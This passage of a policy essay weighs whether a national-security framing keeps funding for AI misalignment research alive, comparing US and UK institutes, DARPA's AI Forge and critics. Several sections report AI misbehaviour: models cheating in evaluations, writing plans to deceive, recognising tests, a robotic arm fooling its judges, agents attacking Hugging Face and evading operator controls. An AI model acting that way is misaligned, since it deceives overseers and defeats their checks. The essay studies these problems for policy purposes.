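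Executive Gov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* lists the renamed consortium's six groups. Their subjects included testing methods, documentation, and chemical and biological security, and one group would work with IARPA on the flaws of language models used for intelligence analysis. None was specifically about goals that a system had learned for itself. By October the consortium also had a "Task Group 8", on the capabilities, monitoring and containment of agents. Its members commented on guidance from NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency about agents that act without instruction and get around their operators' controls, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Events in those five months had apparently changed the consortium's agenda more than the renaming had.

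We can learn even less from the centre's third name. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on the "era of super intelligence", and agencies began replacing "artificial intelligence" with the new term. The order also applied to purely civilian bodies, as stated in the note at the top of NSF's *Super Intelligence*. The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) as part of this government-wide change.

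### Access without much money

A security framing doesn't reliably bring money. NIST has CAISI assess foreign AI systems for backdoors and work with the defence department and the intelligence agencies, but CAISI's budget is about an eighth of the British institute's. Both describe their work as security, so the framing can't explain the difference.

Staffing has been worse. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that the government hired a director in April and dismissed them within days. The next director resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST was also running the centre, other staff had left, and officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people told the AP that closer ties to the White House could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, while others feared that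 they would let politicians alter or mute the centre's findings.

The agency also reported on 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That was either overstated or soon out of date, because on 24 November the centre asked for public comments on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people with dangerous tasks (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). But the draft only covers methods, and outsiders need assessments of named models to judge whether those models are safe.

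Of the four things that security framing is supposed to preserve, the American centre has clearly kept its access to companies. Its budget is small, and it has lost one leader after another. Its legal standing has not improved, since NIST describes the agreements with developers as voluntary.

The centre's official tasks do not include looking for unintended goals in American systems. The closest task is the search for "covert, malicious behavior", which NIST assigns to adversaries' systems. The staff have nevertheless published a post on the centre's research blog about models that cheat in evaluations, which can happen without any adversary's involvement. The British institute similarly took up alignment under a mission that ministers had described in terms of crime and weapons. A broad mission statement seems to matter less than whether the staff have enough money and freedom to interpret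 it.

### Money under other labels

The argument also needs a comparison with research that does not rely on a security framing. The table compares the Alignment Project with three schemes that began within about two years of it.

| Scheme | Start | Money at the start | Danger it began from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (US) | 2023 | $20 million, half of it from philanthropy | Learning systems that behave unsafely |
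| Safeguarded AI (UK) | 2024 | £59 million | Advanced AI that people can't be sure is safe |
| Laboratory for AI Security Research (UK) | November 2024 | £8.2 million | Hostile states that use or attack AI |
| Alignment Project (UK) | July 2025 | £15 million, with partners' contributions | AI systems that do not act as people intend |

The Laboratory for AI Security Research has the clearest security framing of the four. The minister Pat McFadden announced it at a NATO conference on cyber defence, where he warned about Russia and an AI arms race. It brings GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, together with universities and other public bodies. It started with £8.2 million, the smallest sum in the table and about a seventh of what ARIA set aside for Safeguarded AI. The gap in actual spending could be smaller, because that was only initial funding and the intelligence agencies may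 spend more on the same work in secret.

Safeguarded AI began from the possibility that advanced AI could itself cause a catastrophe. ARIA planned for researchers to write a mathematical model of the part of the world an AI system would affect, and to specify what counts as safe there. The system would have to prove that its proposed action kept the risk below an agreed level, and a separate "gatekeeper" would check the proof before allowing the action. This would stop a system with the wrong goal from doing anything the specification forbids, but it would not help if its writers left out something important.

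ARIA published its plan for the programme before the 2024 election, so this research also survived a change of party, even though it wasn't labelled as security. The Act of Parliament that created ARIA prevents ministers from dissolving the agency for ten years and gives it unusual freedom to choose its projects. Neither the British institute nor the American centre gained comparable protection or freedom from its new name. People who want research on misalignment to last might do better to ask for a law like ARIA's than for a security label.

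The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program is harder to use as evidence. NSF ran it with the foundations Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, which paid half. NSF asked researchers how to establish with high confidence that a whole learning system, not just one component, would operate safely. It announced the first $10.9 million of awards in October 2023. The solicitation set only two deadlines, in May 2023 and January 2024.

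The civilian safety scheme was planned as a fixed sum for a fixed number of competitions, as many research programmes are, so its end doesn't show that it lacked a security framing it needed to survive. Trump's return can't explain why the original plan had no third round, because the Biden administration was in office when the scheme began and at both deadlines. A later government might have been more willing to renew a security scheme, but that is a guess, since the solicitation never required anyone to decide on renewal.

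AI research in general still receives civilian funding. NSF says it invests more than $700 million a year. Most of that money pays for subjects other than safety, but redirecting 1.4% of it would match CAISSI's entire budget.

### A safety charity opens an office in Washington

Some safety organisations have decided to work directly with the security agencies. In June 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, set up the Frontier Security Institute in Washington to connect AI developers with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, Congress and allied institutions.

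The reasons the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) gave publicly have more to do with influence and the agencies' needs than with lasting money. In *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026), its executive director, Dan Hendrycks, said that "Frontier AI is now a national security technology" and that the agencies needed partners who understood both fields. Isaac Harris, the new institute's head, worried that the agencies would fall behind as companies extended what AI can do. Harris served in the Navy for 23 years and later advised the defence secretary on China. The chief operating officer, Jeremy Pelter, is a former acting secretary of commerce, whose department includes NIST. Harris and Pelter can get meetings with officials under either party.

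The new institute's first subjects are the security of advanced models, how operators test and use them, and how AI affects stability between states. Its testing work could include unintended goals, since an officer who relies on an agent needs to know whether it will follow orders. But the announcement describes the initial work as limited to problems unique to national security, so misalignment may fall outside it because it affects every user.

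The Center for AI Safety has kept its other research, including work on AI wellbeing and political manipulation, in the parent organisation. This is a sensible hedge, because the researchers in San Francisco can continue with other money if officials lose interest in long-term risks, and the rest of the organisation can survive if the Washington institute loses its access. A university group that depends on one defence contract can't spread its risk this way.

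The institute is too new to show whether the approach works. Its founding is good evidence that some safety researchers expect a security framing to win agencies' support, but they could be wrong. A fairer test would be whether, in a few years, the agencies have paid for research on unintended goals that they would not otherwise have funded.

### What a handful of cases cannot separate

Security programmes also end, as GARD and TrojAI did. Defence needs may last for decades, but a research problem can lose its funding even while the department that paid for it grows. SABER took up part of GARD's subject, but TrojAI's contest no longer funds work to improve the detectors.

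The British increase could also be a response to recent incidents. The October package came three months after the intrusion at Hugging Face and two days after organisations around the world shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in the programming language PHP. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the new money to growing concern about such incidents. An institute still called the AI Safety Institute might have received the same £120 million. The Alignment Project is better evidence of the framing's effect because it started a year before those incidents, but it doesn't show what the government would have funded under the old name.

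The American testing agreements have a similar rival explanation. ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026) attributes the government's new interest in testing partly to Anthropic's Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company withheld it from the public. The newspaper also points to the departure in March of David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI. The government might have reacted to Mythos in the same way even if it had been calling AI testing "safety".

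Mythos doesn't clearly support either side of the argument, though. Officials could see at once why a model that finds software flaws mattered to national security. They might not have reacted the same way to a model that quietly pursues the wrong goal in a research laboratory, however dangerous it was. The security framing may therefore bring money for some AI risks and very little for others, depending on how much they resemble an existing threat.

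Counting more programmes would help. Suppose 80% of security-framed programmes survive a change of government and 50% of the others do. A study would need about 39 programmes of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting even that large a difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Britain and the United States together have far fewer AI assurance programmes than that. Researchers could add programmes from other fields, such as public health, where governments have also moved work between civilian and security budgets. They would have to include programmes that disappeared quietly, because people mostly remember the ones that survived.

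They would also need to record what each programme studied before and after, since an agency can change a programme's title without changing its work, or the reverse. For the British institute, the record might start with its research agendas, its grants and the share of staff assigned to each subject. NIST would first have to publish what its consortium did between 2024 and 2026.

AI Forge may eventually provide a clearer test of whether a security framing makes funding last. It has a security framing and lists misalignment among its problems, but it exists because of a sentence in one president's AI plan. If a president from another party takes office in January 2029 and discards that plan, DARPA will have to decide whether to drop the programme too or keep it as national defence work.

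## The case that a security framing narrows the problems studied

Funding that lasts through a change of government does little about misalignment if it pays for programmes that don't study the problem. Critics of the security framing think it lowers the share of a programme's work that concerns unintended goals, which is *s* in the formula for expected funding above. More research on misalignment would satisfy only some of these critics, though commentators tend to group them together.

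### Critics who want different things

The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), published the week Britain renamed its institute, makes the complaint closest to misalignment. It notes that English speakers talk about safety when a thing, such as an aircraft, might be faulty, and about security when they fear an attack. All the harms on the British government's new list had a clear perpetrator. Worrying only about misuse, the center wrote, is like ignoring an airplane's safety and "only worrying about who the pilot is". The center did not object to the name, and told American policymakers they could copy it if their own institute kept studying faults in the systems themselves.

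The British institute has done better than the center feared, launching the Alignment Project five months later. The warning better fits the American center's official tasks.

In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and feared that nobody in government would now deal with such harms. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact worried that ministers would leave decisions about training data to the largest internet platforms. Even excellent government-funded research on misalignment could leave the concerns about bias unaddressed, because a biased system may be doing exactly what its developer asked.

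The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of AI companies, objects that military adoption of AI weakens safety standards. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West begin with Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who helped invent risk analysis. Starr thought experts should measure a risk and democratic institutions should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people, similar to the risks of everyday life. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have taken over the public's role in that decision by invoking an arms race with China and speculative existential risks.

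They also reject "alignment" as a substitute for safety engineering. In their view, alignment concerns what a system is trying to do, whereas safety concerns the hazards it creates in a particular use. They would probably see more money for misalignment research as part of the problem. That position goes too far, because they also write that safety includes preventing hazards that come from "the system intent itself", and an agent with the wrong goal is such a hazard.

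### An objective nobody checks

A security framing could most directly leave out misalignment by taking the mission as given. A defence agency starts with a task it wants done, so its researchers may assume the objective is correct and study only what could stop the system from achieving it. GARD and SABER both took this approach.

Military engineers can reasonably reply that they already check objectives at another stage. Verification tests whether a system meets its specification, and validation tests whether it serves its purpose in real use. The hypothetical security agent that closes every alert unread would pass verification if the specification required only a certain number of closures per hour, but it should fail validation. Researchers who take the objective as given may simply be leaving validation to others.

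Validation can fail to detect that a system has learned the wrong goal. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes an experiment in which people trained a robotic arm by judging through a camera whether it had grasped an object. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which made it look as if it had grasped the object. The judges were checking throughout whether the arm did what it was meant to do, but their approval reinforced the behavior that misled them.

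The same paper is good evidence that a security framing need not have this blind spot. CNAS distinguishes misalignment from enemy sabotage and from ordinary unreliability, and warns that making a misaligned targeting system more capable could make it more dangerous. It wants agencies to run exercises in which a red team plays a misaligned model with access to email or code and tries to do harm without triggering the safeguards. It also asks DARPA, IARPA and NSF to fund alignment research that companies neglect.

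The foundation Coefficient Giving supported the paper, so it is evidence that outsiders can make the case for alignment in security terms, but not that agencies would have done so unprompted. However, DARPA did include failures of intent in the agenda for AI Forge, so assuming that the objective is correct seems to be a choice that programme managers can avoid.

### Scores for beating known attacks

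A programme that pays for higher scores against known attacks will get defences against those attacks. A researcher who discovers that a system has learned the wrong goal may have no result that counts under the programme's measures.

The best reply to this argument is that defence agencies also fund other kinds of evidence, such as CLARA's logical proofs. *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) reports DARPA officials' complaint that systems centred on machine learning typically have weak assurance, a complaint that does not involve an attacker.

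CNAS gives reasons to be careful about asking agencies to add a score for misalignment, as critics might. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and sometimes that reasoning includes a plan to deceive. If government buyers reject every model that does this, developers may train their models to stop writing such plans down, which would hide the evidence from buyers without removing the deception.

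Something similar could happen with reward hacking. Models that learn to cheat in training can become more deceptive in unrelated work. In research that CNAS describes, telling models during training that cheating was acceptable prevented much of this spread, and developers could address the cheating itself with later instructions. A buyer who only counted how often a model cheated in training would have rated the safer method as worse.

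Models may also recognise that they are being tested. On some tests for misaligned behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated that it might be under evaluation more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model behaved worse. GARD's image classifiers did not have this problem, which is one reason numerical targets suited GARD.

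Numerical targets probably narrow research, but much of the narrowing happens because unintended goals are hard to score. A civilian agency that set such targets would have the same problem.

### Problems without a military customer

In January 2026 the Pentagon reorganised its innovation offices and told DARPA to focus on "military-unique technology development", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*. Misalignment is not unique to the military, since a hospital's scheduling agent can learn the wrong goal just as an army logistics agent can. A DARPA manager who applied the instruction strictly might therefore leave the subject to companies.

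Defenders of military funding can point to its support for basic science. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Picks 20 University Teams for $150M MURI Awards* describes a scheme that will give 20 teams an average of $7.5 million each over five years, compared with AI Forge's twelve months. However, the armed services choose the subject areas, and they picked the 20 winners from 451 initial papers. The projects the article describes concern quantum photonics and materials for hypersonic flight. The scheme shows that defence money can support long-term research, but not that it will fund work on misalignment.

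A stronger reply is that the armed forces need alignment research of their own. CNAS notes that companies usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, while a military system must sometimes keep secrets, deceive an enemy or assist in the use of force. It must do these things only when somebody with authority approves them. War also produces the unfamiliar situations in which a misgeneralised goal is likely to become apparent. In 2025 Kraprayoon suggested that DARPA study how to remove the risks from "rogue agents", and proposed a consortium led by DARPA and NSF, much like the later AI Forge. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, the LessWrong post that shared DARPA's launch letter, called the programme a crucial step towards getting alignment research into military use.

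The military therefore has at least some reason to fund misalignment research. But it wants a model that deceives only with permission, and a method for producing one may be of little use to a hospital that wants a model that never deceives. The military has much less reason to fund research on bias in welfare or policing systems. So the argument that security funding neglects problems the military doesn't need solved supports the Ada Lovelace Institute's complaint better than the Center for AI Policy's.

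### Who may take part, and what they may publish

In its June request to universities, DARPA said it expected to limit AI Forge's lead investigators and other key researchers to American citizens and permanent residents. It also asked whether each university could handle classified work and controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but unclassified government material. In the announcement, reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, Pentagon research chief Emil Michael spoke of "ruthlessly securing" publicly funded research against foreign exploitation. Such rules could shut out capable people and slow the sharing of results.

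DARPA can reply that it describes AI Forge as fundamental research and prefers open-source licences. It told universities not to respond unless they would share their intellectual property with other participants. Asking whether a university can do classified work does not commit anyone to doing it.

The nationality rule also restricts who gets the money more than which problems they study. It even limits how much the funding draws researchers away from earlier work, because those who can't lead a project have less reason to switch to it. The rule would shift research away from misalignment only if misalignment researchers were more often foreign nationals than those who study attacks, and nobody appears to have published figures on that.

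Secrecy may do more damage after a system enters service. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that companies keep their models secret while armed forces classify how they use them, so outsiders can't scrutinise either. A misgeneralised goal may show up only in real use, where classification hides it. Outsiders could debate the goals of the agents at Hugging Face because OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face published accounts of the attack. If a similar agent misbehaved on a classified network, researchers without clearance might never hear about it.

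### Research for a sponsor that wants to deploy

DARPA's hypothesis for AI Forge is that research on interpretability, control and robustness can speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. A researcher who found a reason not to deploy a system would not be delivering the faster adoption that DARPA hopes for.

The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, says in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that the department now treats obstacles in testing and evaluation as "operational risks". He wanted his AI office to define metrics for how fast projects deploy AI and make them "the new benchmarks for programs across the department". The department accepts in its AI strategy, which CNAS quotes, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", so an evaluator who advises delay is arguing against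 written policy.

Scholars of international relations call part of this "securitization." *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* explains that when officials persuade people to see an issue as an urgent threat to survival, they gain the legitimacy to set normal rules aside, whether or not the threat is real. Testing requirements are among the rules they could set aside. The AI Now Institute warned of this when Britain renamed its AI institute, saying that superficial scrutiny could give military AI systems a "clean chit" before they were ready. It wanted evaluation to be insulated from partnerships with industry.

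The counterargument is that armed forces suffer from their own mistakes. CNAS notes that a timing error in a Patriot missile battery let through an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in 1991, and that Patriots shot down a British and an American aircraft in 2003. Such failures led to decades of spending on tests. Officials also sometimes advise against using a technology. Khlaaf and Myers West quote the Navy's chief information officer as saying that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases". Defence-funded researchers have also published discouraging results, such as the TrojAI report's conclusion that nobody can be certain a repaired model is clean.

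These examples show that researchers can publish bad news, but they do not show that bad news stops a deployment. Safety engineers deal with this by fixing an acceptable failure rate before anyone runs a test. At level 3 of the scale that Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce, a system may fail on between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 of the occasions when someone needs it. A tester who wanted 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 1,000 would need *n* trials without a single failure, where

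$$(1-0.001)^n\le 0.05,\qquad\text{so}\quad n\approx 3{,}000.$$

The second version of the security agent, which missed one intrusion in ten, would barely reach the lowest level. If the agency had set the limit in advance, an evaluator who reported this would only be applying a rule.

Three thousand trials without a failure would prove little about an agent that behaves well because it recognises the tests. To rely on such trials, a safety engineer needs research on misalignment. A researcher who finds a wrong goal, in turn, needs a threshold that determines what should follow from the finding. Alignment and safety engineering depend on each other here, although Khlaaf and Myers West treat them as rivals.

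The critics' best-supported argument is about the pressure to deploy, since the evidence comes from the department's own statements. It applies more to the people who test systems for service than to university researchers.

### Obedience to whom?

A separate objection is that defence sponsors want systems that obey the operator, so they may solve misalignment only in the sense of making systems do what the operator intends. AI Forge's usual phrase, for example, is "operator intent". This objection would remain even if defence agencies put all their assurance money into control and alignment.

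Millidge (2025), in *Do We Want Obedience or Alignment?*, makes the general case against relying on obedience. A highly capable system that obeys whoever controls it will also obey someone ruthless. Millidge would rather align systems to public constitutions based on established legal and human-rights precedents. *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025) starts from the optimistic belief that people can build AI that follows the words and intent of its instructions and reports honestly on what it did, but warns that this would not guarantee a good outcome.

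According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for "all lawful purposes", but the company objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On 27 August, federal judge Rita Lin permanently blocked the designation, finding that the government had retaliated against a critic. She saw no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its model.

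Four weeks later an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation, which the Pentagon had made under a different rule. The Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges split two to one. The majority relied on Anthropic's statement that it builds restrictions into Claude, and said the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It did not dispute Lin's conclusions or Anthropic's good intentions.

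If Claude refused an officer's lawful order to help run a fully autonomous weapon, Anthropic would say the model was working as intended, and the officer would disagree. The usual definition of misalignment can't resolve this disagreement, because it refers to what developers or operators intended, and here their intentions conflict. The Pentagon's lexicon, which CNAS cites, defines alignment by whether models represent "human preferences or values", but doesn't specify whose.

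The usual reply is that a system unable to follow any intent is worse for everyone. *Giving AIs safe motivations* supports this by arguing that sabotage, escape and attempts to seize power flagrantly violate almost any reasonable instructions, so operators who agree on little else would all want to prevent them. The July incidents fit this reply, since OpenAI's agents would have left Hugging Face alone if they had obeyed their instructions. Anthropic's operators told an internal model to attack, but it stopped when it worked out that its target was real. The operators would have wanted it to stop, and stopping protected strangers better than following the literal instruction would have.

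A well-controlled agent doesn't benefit everyone. If an agency orders its security agent to search the logs for employees who have contacted journalists, a well-controlled agent can do it, while one that closes everything unread can't. Those employees are better off with the broken agent. Unreliability is poor protection, though, since an agent that reads the logs badly might accuse the wrong people, and an unreliable targeting system can kill civilians whom nobody meant to hit.

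The objection and the reply concern different parts of the research. Making a model follow a public constitution also requires a way to make it follow instructions reliably, so much of the research on control serves Millidge's purpose as well as the Pentagon's. But a defence sponsor has little reason to fund research on when a model should refuse its operator or how the public could check the rules it follows. The Pentagon is removing a model partly because of its built-in refusals, so it seems unlikely to fund work on improving them.

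### An illustrative displacement calculation

The replies above would matter less if security programmes took many people away from research on misalignment. A rough calculation shows how many would be too many. Some of its inputs are invented, so it illustrates the reasoning and does not estimate any programme's effect.

Let *M* be the new money and *c* the cost of one researcher for a year. Let *d* be the share of the programme's research time that would otherwise have gone to misalignment, and *u* the share of its results that are useful for misalignment. If a year of the displaced work would have been fully useful, the net gain in useful years of research is

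$$G=\frac{M}{c}\,(u-d).$$

If *M* is AI Forge's $40 million and each researcher costs $400,000 a year, including computing, the money pays for 100 researcher-years. If the programme drew researchers from each topic in proportion to its share of safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences, *d* would be 2% on the narrow count of misalignment papers and 30% on the broad one. Three of DARPA's first fifteen challenges clearly concerned misalignment, which would make *u* 20%, and ten did not mention an attacker, which would make it 67%. For a programme devoted entirely to attacks, *u* might be 5%.

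| Share of time drawn from misalignment work (*d*) | 5% of results useful | 20% useful | 67% useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +3 years | +18 | +65 |
| 10% | −5 | +10 | +57 |
| 30% | −25 | −10 | +37 |

The programme helps whenever *u* is larger than *d*. A bigger budget increases the gain or loss but doesn't determine which one occurs. On these numbers, AI Forge does harm only if it draws heavily on misalignment researchers and little of its work is useful to them. A programme that studies only attacks does harm at a much lower *d*. A copy of GARD could harm misalignment research more today than the original did in 2019, when few researchers worked on misalignment.

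The two shares can also rise and fall together. If DARPA recruited only misalignment researchers and paid them to continue their existing work, *d* and *u* would both be 100% and the gain would be zero. Any benefit would then depend on how their previous funders used the money saved. If those funders hired replacements for half the people who left, the effective value of *d* would halve. With *d* at 30% and *u* at 20%, that would turn a loss of ten years into a gain of five.

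The least known value is *d*, because nobody can observe what the winners would have done without the award. The Pentagon has published a figure for the money, and researchers can estimate *u* afterwards by trying the programme's tools on models that learned a wrong goal by themselves. Myers found that getting researchers to change topic is expensive, which suggests that *d* is small for a programme on altered images. It may be larger for one on backdoors in language models, where misalignment researchers already know the methods. DARPA could narrow the range by asking every AI Forge applicant what they will work on if their application is rejected.
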